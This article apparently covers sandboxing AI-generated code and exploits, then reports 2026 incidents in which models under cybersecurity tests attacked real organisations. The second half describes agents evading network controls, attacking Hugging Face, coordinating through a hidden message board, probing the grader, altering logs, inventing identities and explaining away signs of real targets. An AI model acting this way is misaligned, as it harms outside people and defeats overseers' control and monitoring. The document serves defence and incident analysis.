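A developer can't tell by reading a generated test where each part came from. If a test opens a settings file, the model may have added that step because the file seemed relevant, or it may have copied the step from a stranger's bug report. Most generated tests are surely harmless, but the developer can't reliably pick out the others, because screening misses some harmful code. A program also normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so a test can open any file that its developer can open. There is therefore a good case for treating everything a model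 generates as untrusted code.

Knowing who made the request doesn't help much either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which an employee unknowingly gave a coding agent a malicious prompt. The agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the prompt came from the agent's own user, the model had little basis for flagging it as malicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

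NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* uses a flaw in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it, to make the same case. The library filtered out dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's security testers got past the filter. The maintainers later added a check by a language model and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA recommends relying on the sandbox and keeping filters as an extra layer. It also calls sandboxing the only reliable boundary, which is too strong because sandboxes fail too.

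### Cost, realism and escapes

Sandboxes take time to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it runs 30, and each needs a new container that takes 300 milliseconds to start, startup alone takes nine seconds. An agent can avoid most of this delay by keeping one sandbox for a whole task, and a fuzzer can start a virtual machine once and run millions of inputs inside it.

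Many sandboxes start slowly because they load one large image with every package that a program might need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this image with a set of small, ready-made snapshots, each of which suits some of the programs that agents write. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches with the same storage, and whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. A sandbox can also save people time. After Anthropic added one to its coding agent, users saw 84 percent fewer permission requests.

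A more serious objection is that a test in a sandbox may not behave as it would in normal use. EvoSuite's branch coverage fell when its security manager blocked files and network connections. Berg, Krodinger and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation*, found that some Python projects won't run at all without a network connection, particular settings or a version-controlled project folder. But a developer can often put substitutes in the sandbox, such as a dummy project or a small server that imitates the real one. Test results can also depend on the machine when there is no sandbox. One of the crashes that Berg and colleagues found occurs on machines without a tensor processing unit, a specialised AI chip that most laptops lack.

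Some tests have to contact a live service, for example to check that a payment company accepts a request. They need careful human review and a credential with very limited permissions.

Sandboxes can also fail. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model with strong hacking skills escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker, a smaller type built for security.

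That model had been instructed to escape. Even a modest sandbox will usually contain accidental damage, such as a cleanup script deleting the wrong folder. The escapes are a reason to isolate exploits and highly capable agents more strongly, and to plan for the sandbox failing. Trail of Bits recommends granting few permissions, installing security updates quickly, limiting how long an agent can work and giving each run a clean environment. An escape also does less damage if the computer outside the sandbox holds nothing valuable.

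### From a separate process to separate hardware

A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or use the network. Code that shares a kernel with the rest of the computer may be able to exploit flaws in that kernel, and a serious flaw may give the code control of the whole computer. Most of the stronger isolation mechanisms put a layer between the code and the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

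The table lists the mechanisms in rough order of strength. The start-up times are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng.

| Mechanism | What the code shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The kernel, and all the files and network access of the user who started it | About 1 ms |
| Container | The kernel, plus whatever files and network access the set-up allows | About 300 ms (Docker) |
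| System-call filter | The kernel, with some of its functions blocked | About 6 ms (Sandlock) |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, but only through a substitute that handles most requests itself | About 200 ms (gVisor) |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs the virtual machine, which has a kernel of its own | About 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Separate hardware | Only the connection between two computers, or the chip and its firmware if the hardware divides one computer into parts | Not given |

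Running a test in a separate process mainly protects the program that started it. Pynguin originally ran its generated tests inside its own process, so a test that crashed the C code in a Python library crashed Pynguin too. Berg and colleagues changed it to run each test in a separate process. Pynguin could then handle 1,438 of 1,648 modules without crashing, up from 625, and the test crashes led the researchers to 32 previously unknown faults.

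Starting all those processes takes time that Pynguin could spend on testing. On another 486 modules, which the researchers had not chosen for their C code, using separate processes raised branch coverage on 53 modules and lowered it on 199. Separate processes also don't protect the user's files, since a test can still delete whatever the user can delete. Berg and colleagues ran their whole experiment inside Docker containers.

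A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. This prevents most accidents, because a test can't delete a folder it can't see. But all containers on a computer use the same kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects all of them.

A system-call filter blocks kernel functions that a program shouldn't need. Docker's default filter blocks 44 of more than 300 system calls. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, which combines such a filter with rules about files and network addresses and needs no administrator rights. The Redis database ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76 percent of that speed in Docker. Sandlock still depends on the host's kernel having no serious flaws, and its developers recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from several users.

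A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. The best known, Google's gVisor, intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the program rarely reaches the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. The connection delay hardly matters to an agent that waits 0.5 to 3 seconds for each model reply, but slower file access would matter more to a test suite that reads thousands of files. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it can't run every program that Docker can.

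A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that omit most of the simulated hardware an ordinary one provides, such as displays and sound cards, which leaves fewer components to attack. Amazon uses Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, and *SideKernel* (2026) names E2B and Vercel among the companies that use it to run agents' code.

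Even a small virtual machine normally relies on the host to enforce its rules. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for cases in which neither the agent nor the host can be trusted. It uses two virtual machines, and the chip isolates each one's memory from the other and from the host. The agent runs in one machine, and all its file and network requests have to go through the other, which holds the rules, the credentials and the log. Even if the agent takes over its own machine completely, the rules still apply and it can't change the log.

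In the Airlock prototype, file-system performance and the delay for short network messages each worsened by less than 15 percent, but network bandwidth fell by at least half. These measurements come from a small development board that only approximates the intended hardware. Airlock assumes that the chip and its firmware have no exploitable flaws. A physically separate computer avoids that assumption, but somebody has to buy it, maintain it and wipe it after each dangerous run.

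How well a sandbox isolates code depends on the product's settings and how quickly it gets updates, as well as on the type of sandbox. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products with default settings on the same server. One group of 28 probes checked whether code inside the sandbox could read details of the host. Two microVM products revealed none and a third revealed one. gVisor revealed two, and the container product Daytona revealed ten, including the serial numbers of the server's disks.

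Such details don't let code escape, though they may help an attacker plan. More worryingly, Daytona started its containers in a privileged mode that switched off several standard protections, which an operator could restore only by changing the product's source code. The products' delays in adopting security fixes for the software they were built on also ranged from none to over 471 days, the longest the researchers could measure. A strong type of sandbox that is more than a year out of date may protect less than a weaker one with current fixes.

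### What the boundary leaves open

A virtual machine doesn't protect folders shared with it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only a few folders, mainly the one its user selects. The agent could still damage anything in that folder, so Cowork offers ways of sharing it that prevent changes or deletions. Links need the same care as in the accidents with cleanup scripts, because the software has to work out where a link leads before it decides whether to allow access.

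Testing on a copy of the project is safer than testing in the original folder, because the developer can throw the copy away if the test goes wrong. Sandlock can get a similar result without a full copy by recording a program's changes separately for the user to review and then keep or discard. It can't undo a message the program has already sent to another computer.

Passwords and access tokens are best kept outside the sandbox. Cowork keeps its user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for the session. Cancelling that token leaves the user's own credentials working. Airlock's second machine adds credentials to approved requests, so an agent can use a credential without reading it. An agent could still misuse any service the rules allow it to reach.

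Egress control limits which outside addresses code in a sandbox can contact. It matters most when the sandbox holds something worth stealing. Most unit tests need no network access, so the simplest and safest rule for them is to block it completely. The usual exception is installing libraries, which requires access to a package repository. The tests that follow usually don't need the network, so Sandlock lets the host withdraw access when they begin.

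A list of permitted addresses can still let data out through a permitted service. In one case that Anthropic describes, Cowork sent files to an outsider through Anthropic's own service, which the list had to allow. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use everything the service can do. A test that is allowed to contact GitHub or a cloud storage company presents a similar risk, because anyone can open an account there.

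Finer rules reduce this risk. Sandlock can restrict a program to certain kinds of request and certain pages on a site. In Wang and Zheng's test, checking each message added about 35 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes. *Tracekit Box* enforces its network rules outside the virtual machine, because hostile code that took over the machine could switch off any rules enforced inside it.

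A test can do harm without touching valuable files, for example by filling the disk or starting programs until the computer stops responding. A sandbox therefore needs limits on memory, disk space, processor use, the number of running programs and total time. Sandlock enforces its memory limit by tracking the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code, but prefer the kernel's built-in limits for code meant to exhaust the machine's resources.

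Limits can also produce misleading results. Berg and colleagues gave each run 4 gigabytes of memory. Some generated tests tried to create arrays of dozens of gigabytes with NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the system stopped these tests. The researchers removed these crashes from their results because none revealed a fault in NumPy.

After the run, the team should destroy the sandbox, because a leftover file or background program could change the result of the next test. The team should first copy out anything worth keeping, including a record of what happened, because isolation also hides the run from the people who should be watching it. Companies that tried Anthropic's Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. For now, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live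 monitoring.

Taking files out of a sandbox is also risky, because programs outside have trusted files written inside it. Fadilpašić (2026) covers this problem in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

### Checking a sandbox from the inside

A sandbox may lack a protection that its operators believe they switched on. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let generated attacks reach real systems. Operators can look for such mistakes with little effort by running harmless probes inside the sandbox and seeing what they can reach.

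In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 checks for this purpose. They cite an industry survey in which 76 percent of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges, and say that researchers sometimes run generated code directly on their laptops. They tried the checks on a working installation of Dyff, an open-source system for evaluating AI models.

Dyff already had most of the protections described above. It ran untrusted code in a container with gVisor, under an ordinary user account, with limits on time and resources. It blocked nearly all network traffic and supplied data only as read-only copies.

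| What the checks try to do | Number of checks | Result in Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven kinds readable, including environment variables; no access to sensors, other users or their programs |
| Explore folders | 6 | Readable, within the container |
| Read file owners, permissions and dates | 3 | Readable, within the container |
| Change files or their permissions | 17 | Writing possible only in the temporary folder and in a system folder about running programs |
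| Contact the outside world | 8 | All blocked |
| Do something dangerous, such as fill the disk or shut the system down | 7 | All blocked |

The most useful finding was that some of Dyff's environment variables, the named settings a system passes to its programs, contained keys and network addresses. This led the team to review whether the container needed them. Most of the other readable details were harmless because they described only the container. The network block would have stopped a program from sending the keys anywhere directly, but a later change to the network rules could have exposed them.

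On a research laptop, every attempt to contact the outside world, restart the computer or shut it down succeeded. The laptop's user could do all these things, so a program started by that user could do them too, without any fault in the laptop.

Rabin and colleagues didn't carry out the most harmful actions. For example, they tested whether code could change a file by checking whether it had permission to. They also counted a check as blocked if it didn't return the expected result, so a faulty check could be counted as a working protection. The checks also don't try to exploit flaws in gVisor or the kernel. A good score is therefore much better evidence that the sandbox is configured correctly than that a skilled attacker couldn't escape.

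The team had also asked three small Code Llama models to write the checks. Only about 16 percent of the code was valid Python as generated, rising to 40 percent after the researchers removed explanations the models had mixed in. The team used handwritten checks instead. Current models would presumably do much better, but a team would still have to confirm that a generated check can detect an open connection before trusting a report that the connection is closed.

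### Running harmful payloads for research

Researchers sometimes have to let a payload succeed to measure it. In the EVOMAL experiments, Wu and colleagues needed to know whether malicious skills that agents had copied would really steal credentials. Their set-up, which they used for about 8,500 trials with planted skills, is a good model for such work.

Before each run, a wrapper replaced all the real environment variables with fake ones. It also created a new home folder containing fake credential files, so a payload that searched for secrets would find some. A stand-in for the attacker's server ran on the same machine, at an address that a computer uses only to reach itself. If this server received a fake credential, the theft had worked without exposing a real secret.

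The researchers also tested other kinds of malware, replacing the harmful part with a harmless imitation. Their ransomware changed at most five dummy files in a temporary folder, and their cryptocurrency miner stopped after 1,000 short calculations. These imitations were good enough to test whether agents would copy the code.

These precautions limit what a payload can find, contact or do. They would protect much less against a payload that attacks the kernel, though none of the imitations did this. A team studying such attacks could use the same fake credentials and local server inside a small virtual machine.

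### One PoC from start to finish

Suppose an agent has produced a PoC for the image parser. It consists of a short script and the image the script creates, whose header overstates the picture's width. The developer wants to know whether the image makes the parser read memory it shouldn't. Each step below deals with a particular kind of harm.

1. Before the PoC arrives, the developer prepares a machine image that contains the parser, compiled with a sanitizer, and the harness. All the necessary libraries are already installed, so the script has no reason to download anything. This prevents it from installing a malicious package under an invented or misleading name.
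2. The developer starts a new small virtual machine from this image and copies the script into it, without sharing any folders. If the script contains a careless cleanup step, it can delete only files in a machine that will soon disappear.
3. The virtual machine has no network connection and no credentials. The script can't steal a password or attack somebody else's server, and it can't repeat the PocketOS accident by finding a live token in an unrelated file.
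4. The host allows the machine one processor core, 2 gigabytes of memory, a small disk and one minute. An overstated width makes memory a real concern. If a header claims that a picture four pixels high is four billion pixels wide, and each pixel takes four bytes, the parser may ask for 64 gigabytes.
5. The script creates the image, and the harness passes it to the parser. A fixed program that the model didn't write reads the parser's exit code and the type of error that the sanitizer reported. It ignores anything that the script prints, so a script can't pass by announcing its own success.
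6. The fixed program returns a single verdict from a short list, such as "bad read", "no crash", "out of memory" or "timed out". The host rejects any other answer and takes no files from the machine. A hostile caption that the parser repeats in an error message therefore never reaches the agent's context, and no program on the host opens a file that the PoC has altered.
7. The host destroys the virtual machine. Nothing that the PoC left behind can affect the next test.

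The developer can repeat the run twice to see whether the crash is reliable, then run the harness on the ordinary four-by-four picture, which shouldn't cause a crash. If it does, the fault is probably in the harness or the set-up. Firecracker starts a machine in about 100 milliseconds, so four new machines add less than half a second.

The verdict is still untrusted text. A PoC that took control of its virtual machine could send back "bad read" without having triggered the flaw. The short list of permitted answers contains no instructions, so such a PoC could only return a wrong answer. The developer should therefore confirm the result before reporting a vulnerability.

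The developer will probably need the full sanitizer report to fix the flaw, because it shows where in the code the error occurred. The report may also contain text from the image, so the safest course is to export it separately, label it as output from an untrusted run and read it as plain text. Any agent that has to read the report should have no network access or live credentials.

If a finished exploit is supposed to read a private file, the developer plants a random token in the file for the fixed program to check. If the exploit is supposed to send the file elsewhere, the receiving server can run inside the same virtual machine, as in the EVOMAL experiments, so the test still needs no outside connection.

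## Generated attacks that reached real systems

In 2026, three organisations that measure how well language models can attack computers found that models under test had attacked real companies and people. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, on 4 August.

In all three cases, testers had asked the models to attack practice targets, and the models attacked other systems while trying to finish the task. None of the cases was traced to poisoned training data or to instructions hidden by an outsider.

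### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. These six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

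Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise built by the outside evaluator Irregular, with the flag on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The review missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

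Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. According to Anthropic, the search found no other incidents as serious. It did find all four known incidents, so it would probably have found similar ones, but it may have missed less obvious ones.

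| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied data about several hundred users of one company and deleted a user account | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it |
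| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Usually called the internet a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped after recognising a real company |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The package was available for less than an hour. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in.

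### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had a much larger incident in July, while running the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Its agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another, unnamed service and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

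Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved used the research model.

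The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The agents expected the grader to check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was correct. Some also altered parts of their activity records, apparently as small trials.

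OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training were already leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

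Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

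These rates are far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. But many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that some actions had limited effects outside the test but found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour.

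### Four causes

| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Open by mistake | No direct internet access, but agents got past the controls | Open on purpose, so that agents could download tools |
| Instructions about scope | A false statement that there was no internet access, and no limits on where to look for the flag | A rule that agents must use one particular vulnerability | No instruction against using the internet to attack or deceive outsiders |
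| Safeguards switched off | Filters on cyberattacks | Filters on cyberattacks, the usual product instructions and a second model's review of risky actions | The developers' filters on cyberattacks |
| The model's judgement | Explained away or misread signs that targets were real | Agents knew that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway | Unclear how far agents understood that their targets were real |

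Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the network boundary around its environments had been closed as intended. OpenAI had a boundary, but it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. Only a few had to find a way through before others could follow.

The safeguards were off because a filter that blocks attacks also blocks a test of attacking skill. When Anthropic later ran the filters from its public models on three of the incidents, the exercise's opening instructions triggered them before the model had done anything. Leaving the filters on would therefore have stopped the tests as well as the incidents.

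More selective safeguards gave mixed results. The judging model that reviews actions in Claude Code would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, possibly because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its agents with the software and instructions from its products could reduce their tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. Testers could probably have kept the instructions to stay within bounds, since these don't prevent a model from attacking a practice target.

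Tasks that agents could not complete, or believed they could not, added to the problem in all three organisations' tests. The research model in Anthropic's tests looked for other targets after its own had shut down automatically. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no solution within its scope.

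### Was the environment or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up and less in the model's behaviour. It withdrew that view in September, saying that it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe, and that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards continuing.

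The case for blaming the environment is that the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so a real website looked like part of the simulation. Security exercises often include realistic details, so realism is weak evidence that a target is real. The prompts also included no list of permitted targets, and the fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had almost the same name as a real one.

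Experiments suggest that better instructions would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed their input and counted how often the models continued.

- When a reminder to attack only the named targets was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped 90 percent of the time. It never stopped without one.
- Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69 percent of unaltered replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, nearly all of it only reading data, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.
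- The research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target if its instructions offered a way to end the task without a penalty.

The models can be faulted for how they handled the evidence they had. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated about 1 percent of them as coming from real systems. Early on, it recognised that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them.

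When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the attack, added signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. The reminder about scope also soon became less effective. Three turns after the reminder, the model stopped only 40 percent of the time.

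The other two models did little better. Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company and questioned its permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. Yet when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that nobody had. In July Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point.

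Each replay begins with a transcript already full of the model's attack, which may encourage the model to continue. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises whose only solution was out of scope, and ran them from the start. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5, 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These percentages are little evidence of how the models behave in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that took such actions generally treated the environment or the people in it, correctly, as fake. But all the models faced the same kind of exercise, so the environment is unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

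Anthropic also points to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In later tests, a version trained on more of these tasks showed less biased reasoning, although Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

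The incidents at OpenAI and AISI are harder to explain by misleading prompts. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which vulnerability to use, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

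Anthropic's models seem to have been able to reach outsiders mainly because of their environment, and clearer instructions would probably have stopped most of those attacks. But the models' poor judgement was a separate failure. A competent human tester who came across a real company's customer records would have stopped and asked, without needing a reminder. At OpenAI, the same kind of failure led models to get out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

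### Harm without hostile input

Filtering training data or screening outside text for hidden instructions would not have prevented these attacks, because the dangerous request was the testers' own.

The closest thing to hostile input was the message board at OpenAI, where agents found requests from other agents and acted on them. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes. No outsider wrote them, but they acted much like planted instructions because they drew agents into work that OpenAI had not assigned. At AISI, an agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI tools might read them. A badly contained test can therefore produce hostile content that someone else's agent later reads.

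A test oracle that checks only for a flag doesn't detect damage elsewhere, which may be one reason Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for so long. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### What the organisations changed

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

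Outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual filters now have to follow a set of rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to find weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists permitted targets and actions.
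- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run and ends it if the model goes too far.

Under the rules, testers should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

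Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts after a run would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's explanations misled it.

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training it. Untrusted code from its models now has to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to all work that involves tools. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. According to OpenAI, the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the run, which the staff on call chose not to do in June.

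AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each exercise has a solution within its scope. It is also reviewing older tests for similar behaviour.

### How far outsiders have checked

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not question the research model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they caught it making mistakes.

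OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, though the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. In an online discussion of the report, one reader objected to these terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the incident. OpenAI's claims about how well the new monitoring would have worked are still based on its own tests.

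Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is narrower and assesses one section of a report from August. It can't replace the investigation, because the reviewers worked from that report alone and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the most serious case.

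AISI also plans a METR review. When AISI published its report in August, the two organisations were still deciding what the review would cover.
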